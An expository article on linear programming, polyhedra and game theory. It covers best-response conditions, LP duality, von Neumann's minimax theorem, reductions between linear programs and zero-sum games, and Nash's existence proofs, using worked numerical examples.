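# Linear programming, polyhedra and the computation of equilibria in games

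## Matrix games, polyhedra and linear programs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann proved its founding theorem in 1928. Linear programming, a branch of optimisation, finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function, such as a total cost, among all the points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. George Dantzig devised its main method in 1947. The two subjects began separately but share a good deal of geometry. The points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities form a polyhedron, a flat-sided body like a cube or a pyramid. In a two-player game, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and most of the conditions for this are also linear inequalities. A computer can therefore find an equilibrium by solving a linear program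 or by searching the corners of a polyhedron.

### Games and best replies

We consider finite games, in which each player has a finite list of choices, called *pure strategies*. A two-player game can be described by two payoff tables of the same shape, A and B. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 simultaneously picks a column. Player 1's payoff is the entry in that row and column of A, and player 2's is the corresponding entry of B. The pair (A, B) is called a *bimatrix game*. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that B = −A, then A alone describes the game, which is called a *matrix game* or zero-sum game. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

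Matching pennies also shows why players need to randomize. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices, but a player who tosses the coin breaks even on average against any opponent. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each pure strategy, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one choice has probability 1. The pure strategies to which a mixed strategy gives a probability above 0 make up its *support*.

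The running example is the following 3 × 2 bimatrix game, which is small enough to work by hand. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| row 2 | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |
| row 3 | 0, 4 | 6, 3 |

The game's two matrices are A = (3 3; 2 5; 0 6) and B = (1 0; 0 2; 4 3), with semicolons separating the rows.

Suppose player 1 uses the mixed strategy x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) and player 2 uses y = (2/3, 1/3). The players draw independently, so row 1 meets column 1 with probability 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9, and the probabilities of the other cells are found in the same way. Player 1's expected payoff is the average of the entries of A weighted by these probabilities, which is 3 · 4/9 + 3 · 2/9 + 2 · 2/9 + 5 · 1/9 = 3. In matrix notation this is xᵀAy, where xᵀ is the column x written as a row. Player 2's expected payoff is xᵀBy, which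 here equals 1 · 4/9 + 2 · 1/9 = 2/3.

A *best response* to the opponent's strategy is one that maximizes a player's own expected payoff. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. John Nash introduced the idea for any finite number of players and proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) still use this definition for two players in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*.

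Checking a best reply straight from the definition looks like an endless job, since there are infinitely many mixed strategies to compare. There is a shortcut. Take the vector Ay, which lists what each row earns on average against y, and let u be its largest entry. Any mixed strategy x earns a weighted average of those entries, so it can't earn more than u, and it falls short by

u − xᵀAy = x₁(u − (Ay)₁) + x₂(u − (Ay)₂) + … 

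Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the shortfall is zero only if every term is zero, meaning that each row either has probability zero or earns the full u. This is the *best-response condition*: a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in its support is a best reply. The condition is trivial, as Nash said of an early form of it, but nearly every algorithm for computing equilibria uses it. It replaces infinitely many comparisons with one for each pure strategy. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) also states the condition for any finite number of players.

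In the running game, the three rows give player 1 expected payoffs of 3, 3 and 2 against y = (2/3, 1/3). Player 1's strategy x = (2/3, 1/3, 0) uses only the first two rows, which both give the maximum. Against x, column 1 gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2/3 · 1 = 2/3 and column 2 gives 1/3 · 2 = 2/3, so any mix of the two columns is a best response. The pair (x, y) is therefore an equilibrium, with payoffs 3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

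Player 2's payoffs determine x, and player 1's payoffs determine y. Player 1 gains nothing by choosing row 1 twice as often as row 2, since both earn 3, but with any other proportions player 2 would prefer one column to the other. Suppose player 1 always plays row 2, which at first does not lower player 1's payoff. Player 2's best reply is column 2, and player 1 then prefers row 3. Against row 3, player 2 switches to column 1, to which player 1's best reply is row 1. Row 1 and column 1 are best replies to each other, so they form a second equilibrium, with payoffs 3 and 1.

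### Polyhedra and their two descriptions

A *polyhedron* is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, and a *polytope* is a polyhedron that does not run off to infinity. The unit square is the polytope of points (z₁, z₂) with z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1. Mixed strategies form a polytope as well. Player 1's strategies in the running game are the points with x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, a flat triangle in three-dimensional space whose corners are the three pure strategies. (An equation counts as two opposite inequalities.)

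In any dimension, a *face* of a polyhedron is the set of its points where some linear function is largest. On the square, z₁ + z₂ is largest only at (1, 1), while z₁ is largest along the whole right-hand side. A face that consists of one point is a *vertex*, or corner, and a face of dimension one is an *edge*. A *facet* is a face whose dimension is one less than the polyhedron's. The facets of a cube are its six squares, and the facets of a square are its four sides.

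Another description of a vertex is easier to use in computation. An inequality is *tight* at a point if its two sides are equal there. *HV-symmetric polyhedra and bipolarity* (Avis, 2024) defines a vertex of a polyhedron in d dimensions as a point of the polyhedron that is the unique solution of d of its inequalities written as equations. On the square, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 give the corner (1, 0), while z₁ = 0 and z₁ = 1 have no common solution. One could find all vertices by solving the equations for every choice of d inequalities and discarding solutions that violate any of the remaining inequalities. The number of choices grows very quickly, so this is more a proof that the task is finite than a practical method.

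A polytope is also the set of all weighted averages of its vertices, so it has two complete descriptions. The *H-representation* lists its inequalities (H stands for halfspace, the set of points on one side of a flat boundary), and the *V-representation* lists its vertices. The V-representation of an unbounded polyhedron must also include some directions, or rays. Avis gives the example of the wedge z₁ ≥ 1, z₂ ≥ 1, which has the vertex (1, 1) and the rays (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, every description of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind.

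Inequalities make it easy to test whether a point belongs to a polytope, or to intersect two polytopes by combining their lists, while vertices make it easy to project a polytope to a lower dimension. Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, describe the conversion between the two representations as a bottleneck in several applications, including software verification.

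The cube shows why converting inequalities to vertices can take so long. The d-dimensional cube consists of the points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Describing it takes 2d inequalities, but it has 2^d vertices, one for each way of setting every coordinate to 0 or 1. For d = 20, that means 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices. Allamigeon and colleagues timed lrslib, a standard program for the conversion, on cubes like these. It took 55 seconds for d = 20 and 254 seconds for d = 22. Any program for this conversion takes time exponential in d on cubes, because it must write out all 2^d vertices.

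Finding the vertices of a polytope can take a long time even when there are few of them. The cross-polytope, the d-dimensional version of the octahedron, has 2d vertices and 2^d facets, the reverse of the cube. In ten dimensions it has 1,024 inequalities and only 20 vertices, yet lrslib took 4,287 seconds to find them. Ten tight inequalities are enough to fix a point in ten dimensions, but 512 are tight at each vertex here. Because lrslib works through sets of ten tight inequalities, it reaches the same vertex repeatedly through different sets. According to Fukuda's *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation* (2022), some algorithms run in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output when no vertex has more than d tight inequalities, but none is known to do so for all polytopes.

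### Linear programs and their duals

A *linear program*, or LP, asks for the largest (or smallest) value of a linear function over a polyhedron. Here is one with two variables:

maximise 3z₁ + 2z₂ subject to z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4, z₁ ≤ 3, z₂ ≤ 3, z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0.

The permitted points form a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 3). The function takes the values 0, 9, 11, 9 and 6 at these corners. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so no point can give a higher value than the best corner. The maximum is therefore 11, at (3, 1).

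There is a way to be sure of the 11 without looking at the corners at all. Double the first inequality and add the second: 2(z₁ + z₂) + z₁ ≤ 8 + 3. The left side is exactly 3z₁ + 2z₂, so no permitted point exceeds 11. Other multipliers give other upper bounds, and the search for multipliers that give the lowest bound is itself a linear program, the *dual* of the first. With multipliers w₁, w₂, w₃ for the three upper limits, it reads: minimise 4w₁ + 3w₂ + 3w₃ subject to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 3, w₁ + w₃ ≥ 2 and w₁, w₂, w₃ ≥ 0. The constraints make sure that the combined inequality covers at least 3z₁ + 2z₂. In general the pair looks like this, with a table of numbers M and lists b and c:

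- Primal: maximise cᵀz subject to Mz ≤ b, z ≥ 0.
- Dual: minimise bᵀw subject to Mᵀw ≥ c, w ≥ 0.

If the primal contains an equation in place of an inequality, its multiplier in the dual may have either sign.

*Weak duality* is the statement that every permitted w gives an upper bound on every permitted z, and its proof fits on one line:

cᵀz ≤ wᵀMz ≤ wᵀb.

The first step uses Mᵀw ≥ c and z ≥ 0, and the second uses Mz ≤ b and w ≥ 0. By *strong duality*, if both programs have permitted points, then both have optimal solutions and the optimal values are equal, as in the example, where w = (2, 1, 0) gives 8 + 3 = 11. The proof takes more work than the line above. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) also shows that if the primal has no permitted points and the dual has some, then the dual has no finite optimum.

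Since the two values are equal, both steps in the one-line chain must be equalities. A multiplier can therefore be positive only where its inequality is tight, and a variable can be positive only where its dual inequality is tight. This is *complementary slackness*. At the optimum (3, 1), the limit z₂ ≤ 3 is not tight, so its multiplier is 0. Each of the other multipliers gives the increase in the optimal value when its limit is raised by 1. For example, raising the limit on z₁ + z₂ from 4 to 5 moves the optimum to (3, 2) with value 13, a gain of 2, which is w₁.

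The *simplex method* solves a linear program by moving along edges from corner to corner. In the pentagon, it can start at (0, 0), where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 are tight. Increasing z₁ raises the function, so the method does this until z₁ ≤ 3 becomes tight at the corner (3, 0). It then increases z₂ until z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4 becomes tight at (3, 1). Both edges out of (3, 1) lower the function, so the method stops. Each exchange of one tight inequality for another is a *pivot*. The number of pivots depends on the choice of edge. A walk that starts by increasing z₂ passes through (0, 3) and (1, 3) and needs three pivots instead of two. Dantzig thought of stepping along edges in the summer of 1947 but, as he recalled in *Origins of the Simplex Method*, at first rejected the idea outright because he felt that it had to be inefficient. The method is fast in practice, although for the usual rules for choosing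 an edge, specially built polyhedra force an enormously long walk.

A corner with no better neighbour is optimal because the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. If some distant point were better, the objective function would improve steadily along the segment towards it, starting with the first step. Convex optimisation is the wider class of problems that minimise a convex function over a convex set, whose boundary may be curved. In these problems, every local optimum is global.

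### Best replying as a linear program

Finding an equilibrium doesn't look like a linear program at first. Player 1's expected payoff xᵀAy multiplies the unknown probabilities of one player by those of the other, and products of unknowns aren't linear. But if y stays fixed, Ay is just a list of numbers. A best reply to y is then a solution of a linear program, as von Stengel (2002), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, sets out:

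maximise xᵀ(Ay) subject to x₁ + x₂ + … = 1, x ≥ 0.

The one equation gives the dual a single variable u, which may have either sign:

minimise u subject to u ≥ (Ay)ᵢ for every row i.

So the dual value is the smallest number that no row's payoff exceeds, which is the best-reply payoff. In the running game with y = (2/3, 1/3), the primal maximises 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ over the triangle of mixed strategies, and its optimal face is the whole edge between row 1 and row 2. The dual finds the smallest u that is at least 3, 3 and 2, which is 3. Complementary slackness requires xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ) = 0 for every row i, which is the best-response condition. Row 3 has a slack of 1, so it has probability 0.

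The inequalities u ≥ (Ay)ᵢ contain no x, so they remain linear when y is again treated as an unknown, along with u. Let q be the probability of column 2 in the running game. The three rows then give the inequalities u ≥ 3, u ≥ 2 + 3q and u ≥ 6q, and the points (q, u) that satisfy them, with q between 0 and 1, lie on or above a bent line. This region is a polyhedron with vertices at q = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The equilibrium strategy y = (2/3, 1/3) corresponds to the vertex at q = 1/3, where rows 1 and 2 have the same expected payoff.

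Player 2's best replies yield the same kind of system, with a payoff v and the table B. Together, (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when some numbers u and v satisfy

- x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, and each player's probabilities add up to 1;
- (Ay)ᵢ ≤ u for every row i, and (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ v for every column j;
- xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ) = 0 for every row i, and yⱼ(v − (Bᵀx)ⱼ) = 0 for every column j.

The first two lines describe polyhedra. Only the third, the complementary slackness conditions, contains products of unknowns, and requiring each product to be zero means requiring one of two linear inequalities to be tight. With three players, even the second line is not linear, because a pure strategy's expected payoff multiplies the probabilities of two opponents. With two players, the products in the third line sum to u + v − xᵀ(A + B)y. None of them can be negative, so they all vanish exactly when their sum does. In a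 matrix game, B = −A, so the sum is u + v and the third line reduces to the linear equation u + v = 0. The equilibria of a matrix game are therefore the solutions of a system of linear equations and inequalities.

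## The minimax theorem and linear programming duality (1928–1951)

The equilibria of a matrix game are the solutions of a linear system, and von Neumann's theorem of 1928 shows that this system always has a solution. Let M be the payoff table, where player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they meet. Then there are mixed strategies x for player 1 and y for player 2, and a number u, such that x earns player 1 at least u against every column and every row earns at most u against y. Von Neumann thought that "there was nothing worth publishing until the Minimax Theorem was proved" (quoted in Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani, 2024, *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem*).

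### Floors and ceilings

If player 1 has to announce x before player 2 moves, player 2 will choose a column whose entry in Mᵀx is lowest. That entry is the *floor* of x, the least player 1 can expect. The *ceiling* of y is the largest entry of My, the most player 2 can expect to pay. The floor of x never exceeds the ceiling of y, because the expected payoff xᵀMy lies between them.

In the game with payoff matrix M = (2 0; 1 3), where player 2 pays player 1, the row minima are 0 and 1 and the column maxima are 2 and 3. With pure strategies, player 1 can guarantee receiving at least 1, and player 2 can guarantee paying at most 2. Mixed strategies close this gap. If player 1 plays row 1 with probability p, the expected payment is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p against column 1 and 3 − 3p against column 2. The first increases with p and the second decreases, so their minimum is largest where they are equal,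 at p = 1/2, and there it is 3/2. If player 2 plays column 1 with probability q, the expected payment is 2q against row 1 and 3 − 2q against row 2. Their maximum is smallest at q = 3/4, where it is also 3/2.

The *minimax theorem* is the statement that this happens in every matrix game:

max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy.

The common number is the *value* of the game. A *max-min strategy* of player 1 has a floor equal to the value, a *min-max strategy* of player 2 has a ceiling equal to it, and both are called *optimal*. Any optimal x and any optimal y together form an equilibrium, and all equilibria of a matrix game have the same payoffs. In the running game, by contrast, player 2's average payoff is 2/3 in one equilibrium and 1 in another.

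Von Neumann's first proof had nothing to do with linear programming. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, argues that in 1928 he did not yet see the theorem as one about linear inequalities, and that he gave a completely different proof in 1944, in his book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In between, in 1938, Jean Ville had found the right theorem about inequalities. For any table M, exactly one of these holds:

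- player 2 has a mixed strategy y with My ≤ 0 in every row;
- player 1 has a mixed strategy x with Mᵀx > 0 in every column.

By Ville's theorem, either player 1 has a strategy x that yields a positive amount in every column of M, or player 2 has a strategy y with a ceiling of at most 0, meaning that player 1 gets at most 0 in every row. Both can't hold, since xᵀMy would then be both positive and not positive. It is harder to prove that one of them must hold, but the minimax theorem then takes only a few lines. Let f be the highest floor, the largest amount player 1 can guarantee, and subtract f from every entry of M. The highest floor is now 0, so player 1 has no strategy that yields a positive amount in every column. By Ville's theorem, player 2 then has a strategy with a ceiling of at most 0, and its ceiling in the original game is at most f.

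In 1946 Lynn Loomis published a self-contained proof, by induction on the number of rows plus columns, that von Stengel thinks should be the standard one in textbooks. Let x have the highest floor, f, and y the lowest ceiling, u, so that f ≤ u. If every column yields exactly f against x and every row earns exactly u against y, then xᵀMy equals both f and u, so f = u. Otherwise some row or column is slack. Suppose row k earns less than u against y (for a slack column, exchange the players). The game without row k has a value r by induction, and r ≤ f because player 1 has lost an option. If r were less than u, player 2 could mix into y a little of an optimal strategy from the smaller game. Every remaining row would then earn less than u, and so would row k if the added amount was small enough. But no strategy has a ceiling below u, so r cannot be less than u. Since r ≤ f ≤ u, all three are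 equal.

### The linear program of a matrix game

Dantzig went to see von Neumann about linear programming in October 1947. He tried to describe an Air Force planning problem, von Neumann snapped at him to get to the point, and Dantzig put a bare geometric and algebraic version on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann stood up, said "Oh that!", and lectured for an hour and a half on the mathematical theory of linear programs, as Dantzig recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (1982). Brooks and Reny (2023) write in *A canonical game* that he evidently explained duality and how to turn a game into a linear program.

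Player 1's search for the highest floor is a linear program, because "f is at most the smallest of these numbers" means the same as "f is at most each of them". For M = (2 0; 1 3) it reads:

maximise f subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ f, 3x₂ ≥ f, x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Player 2 looks for the lowest ceiling:

minimise u subject to 2y₁ ≤ u, y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ u, y₁ + y₂ = 1, y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

These two programs are duals of each other. To see this, look for the best upper bound on f that player 1's constraints imply. Give the two column constraints multipliers y₁, y₂ ≥ 0 and add them up:

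f(y₁ + y₂) ≤ x₁(2y₁) + x₂(y₁ + 3y₂).

To have f alone on the left, the multipliers must add up to 1, so they form a mixed strategy y of player 2. The brackets on the right are then the entries of My, which are the rows' payoffs against y. If u is at least as large as each of them, the right side is at most u(x₁ + x₂) = u. So every y and every such u give the bound f ≤ u, and player 2's program is to find the lowest such bound. The same steps work for a table of any size. In the example, y = (3/4, 1/4) makes both brackets 3/2, so no x has a floor above 3/2, and x = (1/2, 1/2) has a floor of exactly 3/2.

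Both programs always have permitted points, since any mixed strategy works if we set f to its floor or u to its ceiling. By strong duality their optimal values are equal, which is the minimax theorem. Solving player 1's program also gives player 2's optimal strategy, as the list of multipliers.

Von Neumann wrote a note on duality in 1947, but it wasn't published until 1963, when it appeared in his collected works six years after his death, according to *Learning The Origin Of "Duality"*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear. The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker and his students Harold Kuhn and David Gale produced the first written proof of the duality theorem, as Adler and colleagues point out. When Dantzig presented his model to economists in Madison in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". According to the National Academy of Sciences'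 memoir of Dantzig (2024), von Neumann defended him by arguing that the model is meant for applications that satisfy its axioms.

### Dantzig's game

In 1951 Dantzig, and separately Gale, Kuhn and Tucker, published papers in the same volume on the link between games and linear programs. For the next sixty years most people considered the two subjects equivalent. This can mean that the minimax theorem and strong duality each have a short proof from the other, or that a method for solving every problem of one kind can be used to solve every problem of the other. Because a matrix game can be written as a linear program, strong duality gives a short proof of the minimax theorem, and any method for solving linear programs also solves matrix games. Going from games to linear programs turned out to be much harder.

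Start with any linear program and its dual in the general form given earlier, with objectives cᵀz and bᵀw. By weak duality, nonnegative z and w are optimal if they satisfy

Mz ≤ b, Mᵀw ≥ c, bᵀw ≤ cᵀz.

In a game with value 0, an optimal strategy of player 2 satisfies inequalities that have only 0 on the right, whereas here b and c stand alone. Dantzig, who credited Tucker with the idea, introduced an extra unknown t ≥ 0 to multiply them:

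Mz − bt ≤ 0, −Mᵀw + ct ≤ 0, bᵀw − cᵀz ≤ 0.

Now the unknowns w, z and t can be probabilities, and the coefficients form a payoff table D.

| rows | columns for w | columns for z | column for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per constraint | 0 | M | −b |
| one per variable | −Mᵀ | 0 | c |
| last | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

The table D is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that flipping it about its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. The game is therefore the same for both players. If both use the same strategy s, the payoff sᵀDs equals its own negative, so it is 0. Neither player can guarantee a gain, because the opponent could copy the strategy, so the value of the game is 0. By the minimax theorem, player 2 has a mixed strategy (w, z, t) that keeps player 1's expected payoff at or below 0, and this strategy satisfies the three inequalities.

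If t > 0, the points z/t and w/t satisfy the original inequalities, so they are optimal solutions of the linear program and its dual.

If bᵀw < cᵀz, then t must be 0, since z/t and w/t would otherwise violate weak duality. Then Mz ≤ 0 and Mᵀw ≥ 0, and either cᵀz > 0 or bᵀw < 0. Brooks and Reny call such a pair (z, w) an *unbounded direction*. If cᵀz > 0 and the linear program has a permitted point, we can add any positive multiple of z to that point without breaking a constraint. The objective then grows without bound, so by weak duality the dual has no permitted point. The case bᵀw < 0 is symmetric. At least one of the two programs therefore has no permitted point, and neither has an optimal solution.

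That leaves t = 0 with bᵀw = cᵀz, and then the strategy may tell us nothing. An example from von Stengel shows how easily this happens. Maximise z₂ subject to z₂ ≤ 1, with z₁, z₂ ≥ 0. The maximum is obviously 1, and z₁ can be anything. Dantzig's game for it is

| | w | z₁ | z₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| row 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| row 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

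Without the second row and column, this game is rock, paper, scissors. If player 2 plays w, z₂ and t with probability 1/3 each, the ceiling is 0, and dividing by t = 1/3 gives the right answer, z₂ = 1 and w = 1. But the column z₁ on its own also has ceiling 0. An algorithm for games could equally return that strategy, which has t = 0 and gives no information about the optimum. Changing the numbers slightly doesn't help either. If the objective is εz₁ + z₂ for some tiny ε > 0, it has no maximum.

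Both 1951 papers mention the gap, as Adler notes in *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* (2013). The usual fix was to show that some optimal strategy always has t > 0 or bᵀw < cᵀz. This is true, but it can't be used to prove duality, because it already implies *Farkas's lemma*: either Mz ≤ b has a solution z ≥ 0, or there are multipliers w ≥ 0 with Mᵀw ≥ 0 and bᵀw < 0, which combine the constraints into a contradiction. Von Stengel derives the lemma from this fix by setting c = 0 in Dantzig's game. A strategy with t > 0 then gives the solution z/t, and one with bᵀw < 0 gives the multipliers. Strong duality follows from Farkas's lemma in half a page, without games.

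### Closing the gap

Adler repaired the proof and the computation separately. The proof goes from Ville's theorem, which is nearly the minimax theorem, through Gordan's theorem and Tucker's theorem. *Gordan's theorem* states that either Mz = 0 has a solution z ≥ 0 other than 0, or some combination of the rows of M is positive in every column. *Tucker's theorem* is stronger: there are a solution z ≥ 0 of Mz = 0 and a combination p ≥ 0 of the rows such that in each column exactly one of z and p is positive. Adler's proof applies it to M with −b as an extra column, whose unknown is t. If t > 0, dividing the other unknowns by t gives a solution x ≥ 0 of Mx = b. Otherwise p is positive in the last column, and the coefficients of the combination are the multipliers of Farkas's lemma.

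Tucker's theorem can be derived from Gordan's. Let z̃ be a solution with as many positive entries as possible. We can treat the variables that are positive in z̃ as unrestricted, because adding a large enough multiple of z̃ to any solution makes them positive, and so we can eliminate them by ordinary algebra. The remaining equations have no nonnegative solution except 0, so Gordan's theorem gives a combination of their rows that is positive in every column.

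The same trick works as an algorithm. Adler restates the linear program as a search for a solution z ≥ 0 of Mz = b and writes a Dantzig game for it. If the game's answer is uninformative, it gives a z̃ of this kind, so we eliminate its variables and solve the game of the smaller problem. With n variables this takes at most n games. One game is enough if we first add the constraint that the variables sum to at most a large number β. For m equations with whole-number entries of size at most θ, β = m(√m·θ)ᵐ + 1 is large enough. For ten equations and entries up to 10 that is 10¹⁶ + 1, which a computer can easily write down. Either way, a fast solver for games gives a fast solver for linear programs. This also holds for strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the input numbers.

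Von Neumann's linear program for a game immediately yields the minimax theorem, but Adler's proof that his single game solves linear programs relies on strong duality. Brooks and Reny wanted one game that would both solve a linear program and prove strong duality. In their game, player 2 proposes a solution and player 1 looks for a fault in it. Player 2 has a column for each variable of the linear program and its dual, and one idle column. Multiplying the probabilities by a large constant α turns them into proposed values of z and w. Player 1's rows stand for the inequalities Mᵀw ≥ c, Mz ≤ b and bᵀw ≤ cᵀz, and the payoff from each row is the amount by which the proposal violates its inequality. If the value of the game is 0, player 2's optimal strategy violates no inequality, so it gives a pair of optimal solutions. If the value is positive, every optimal strategy of player 1 contains an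 unbounded direction. The minimax theorem guarantees that optimal strategies exist, so strong duality follows. The constant α must exceed the sum of the coordinates at every corner of a related polyhedron, which is possible because there are finitely many corners. A smaller α would be enough to find a solution when one exists, but player 1's optimal strategy might then not contain an unbounded direction.

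Von Stengel keeps Dantzig's table and adds one row, with 1 in every column for w and z and −K in the column for t, where K is a large number. If player 2 leaves out the column for t, the new row gives player 1 a payoff of 1, so player 2 now has a reason to use that column. With K = 3 in the example above, player 2 must play w, z₂ and t with the same probability a, since otherwise one of the rock-paper-scissors rows gives player 1 a positive payoff. Player 2 plays z₁ with the remaining probability 1 − 3a. The payoff to player 1 from the new row is then 2a + (1 − 3a) − 3a = 1 − 4a, which is at most 0 only if a ≥ 1/4. Every optimal strategy of player 2 therefore has t ≥ 1/4, and dividing by t gives z₂ = 1.

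If the objective is instead z₁ + z₂, which has no maximum, the value of the extended game becomes 1/5. Player 1's only max-min strategy is to play the row for z₁ with probability 4/5 and the new row with probability 1/5, and this strategy gives the direction in which the objective grows without bound. The value also determines how much the dual's constraints must be relaxed to make it feasible. The dual contains the impossible constraint 0·w ≥ 1, which must be relaxed by 1, and von Stengel's formula for the required slack, (K + 1)/(1/v − 1) with v = 1/5, gives 1.

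In general the value is 0 if both programs have permitted points and positive otherwise. When the value is 0, player 2's min-max strategies always have t > 0. Player 1 can copy one of them but may also have other max-min strategies. In the first example, row 2 alone guarantees 0 and is as uninformative as before. Von Stengel is therefore slightly wrong to write in the abstract that any max-min strategy gives an optimal solution or shows that none exists.

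Von Stengel proves the properties of the extended game without using strong duality, so this game also establishes equivalence in both senses. The large number appears in only one place, whereas Brooks and Reny's game multiplies all of M by α and fills the empty blocks of the table. Brooks and Reny suggest that their game may allow the shortest and most elementary proof.

### Hide and seek

In all the games built on Dantzig's table, each player's strategy contains both a z and a w, so both players work on both programs at once. Adler and colleagues find this unnatural, because the two players of a matrix game have opposite aims. They start instead from a game that von Neumann published in 1953 for the *assignment problem*. The problem is to assign n workers to n different jobs so that their total worth is as large as possible, where worker i is worth φᵢⱼ > 0 in job j. In the game, player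 2 hides in one cell (i, j) of the table of worths, and player 1 names a row or a column. If that row or column contains the cell, player 2 pays 1/φᵢⱼ to player 1, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose the worths are (4 3; 3 1). A greedy choice takes the 4 first and is left with the 1, for a total of 5, while the other assignment is worth 3 + 3 = 6. Player 2 optimally hides in the two cells worth 3 with probability 1/2 each, so the expected payment is 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 whichever row or column player 1 names. Player 1 guarantees an expected payment of at least 1/6 by naming row 1 and column 1 with probability 1/3 each and row 2 and column 2 with probability 1/6 each. The value of the game is the reciprocal of the best total, and player 2 hides only in the cells of the best assignment. For n = 10 there are 3,628,800 assignments, but the game's payoff matrix has only 20 rows and 100 columns.

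The reciprocals come from a shorter form of the linear program of a game. If the value is positive, divide player 2's constraints My ≤ u by u and write z = y/u. The entries of z add up to 1/u, so the lowest ceiling corresponds to the largest sum:

maximise z₁ + z₂ + … subject to Mz ≤ 1 in every row, z ≥ 0.

For M = (2 0; 1 3) the solution is z = (1/2, 1/6), with sum 2/3, and multiplying z by the value 3/2 gives y = (3/4, 1/4). Conversely, any linear program of this form defines a game. The assignment problem takes this form if we measure each cell in units of worth, which divides its column by φᵢⱼ.

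Adler and colleagues do the same with any linear program in which b and c are positive. They divide each row of M by its limit bᵢ and each column by its coefficient cⱼ, so that the payoffs are Mᵢⱼ/(bᵢcⱼ). The earlier example maximises 3z₁ + 2z₂ subject to z₁ + z₂ ≤ 4, z₁ ≤ 3 and z₂ ≤ 3, and has the optimum 11 at (3, 1). Its game is (1/12 1/8; 1/9 0; 0 1/6). Player 2's optimal strategy is (9/11, 2/11), the shares that the two variables contribute to the total of 11. Player 1's is (8/11, 3/11, 0), the shares that the three limits contribute to the dual total 4 · 2 + 3 · 1 + 3 · 0. The value is 1/11. In economic terms, player 2 plans production and picks a good, player 1 supplies resources and picks a scarce resource, and the payment is the share of that resource that the good uses up per unit of profit.

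For these programs the game gives equivalence in both senses without large constants. If the value of the game is positive, the minimax theorem gives solutions to the linear program and its dual with equal objective values, which is strong duality. If the value is zero or negative, player 2's strategy is a direction in which the objective grows without limit. Dantzig's original game also works when b and c are positive, because even a strategy with t = 0 then contains such a direction. Adler and colleagues extend their method to programs where M has no negative entries and b and c are arbitrary, by first removing the problematic rows and columns. They leave open whether every linear program has a game in which one player solves the primal and the other the dual.

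## Nash equilibria as pairs of labelled vertices (1950–1964)

In a matrix game, each player can find an optimal strategy by solving a linear program, and any pair of optimal strategies, one for each player, forms an equilibrium. This fails once the payoffs are no longer opposed. In the running game, player 1's safest strategy is row 1, which guarantees 3, and player 2's is y = (2/3, 1/3), which guarantees 2/3. Each solves a linear program built from that player's own payoff table. But the two strategies don't form an equilibrium, because against row 1 player 2 earns 1 from column 1 and 0 from column 2, and would do better to play only column 1. Finding an equilibrium requires using both tables at once.

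### Nash's existence proofs

Linear programming duality proves that every zero-sum game has an equilibrium, but the proof does not extend to bimatrix games in general. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that equilibria exist in finite games with any number of players. He assigned to each combination of strategies the set of combinations in which every player replies optimally to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set, and that combination is an equilibrium.

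In 1951 Nash replaced this with a proof based on Brouwer's theorem, by which every continuous map from a solid ball (or any body that can be deformed into one, such as a polytope) to itself leaves some point fixed. The gain of a pure strategy is how much more it would earn than the player's current mixed strategy, or 0 if it would earn less. Nash's map adds each gain to the probability of its pure strategy, then divides by 1 plus the player's total gain so that the probabilities again add up to 1. At an equilibrium all gains are 0, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the map changes nothing. Each player plays with positive probability at least one pure strategy that earns no more than their mixed strategy, so its gain is 0. The map only divides this strategy's probability by 1 plus the total gain, and since the probability doesn't change, the total gain must be 0. No player can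 then improve, so the fixed point is an equilibrium.

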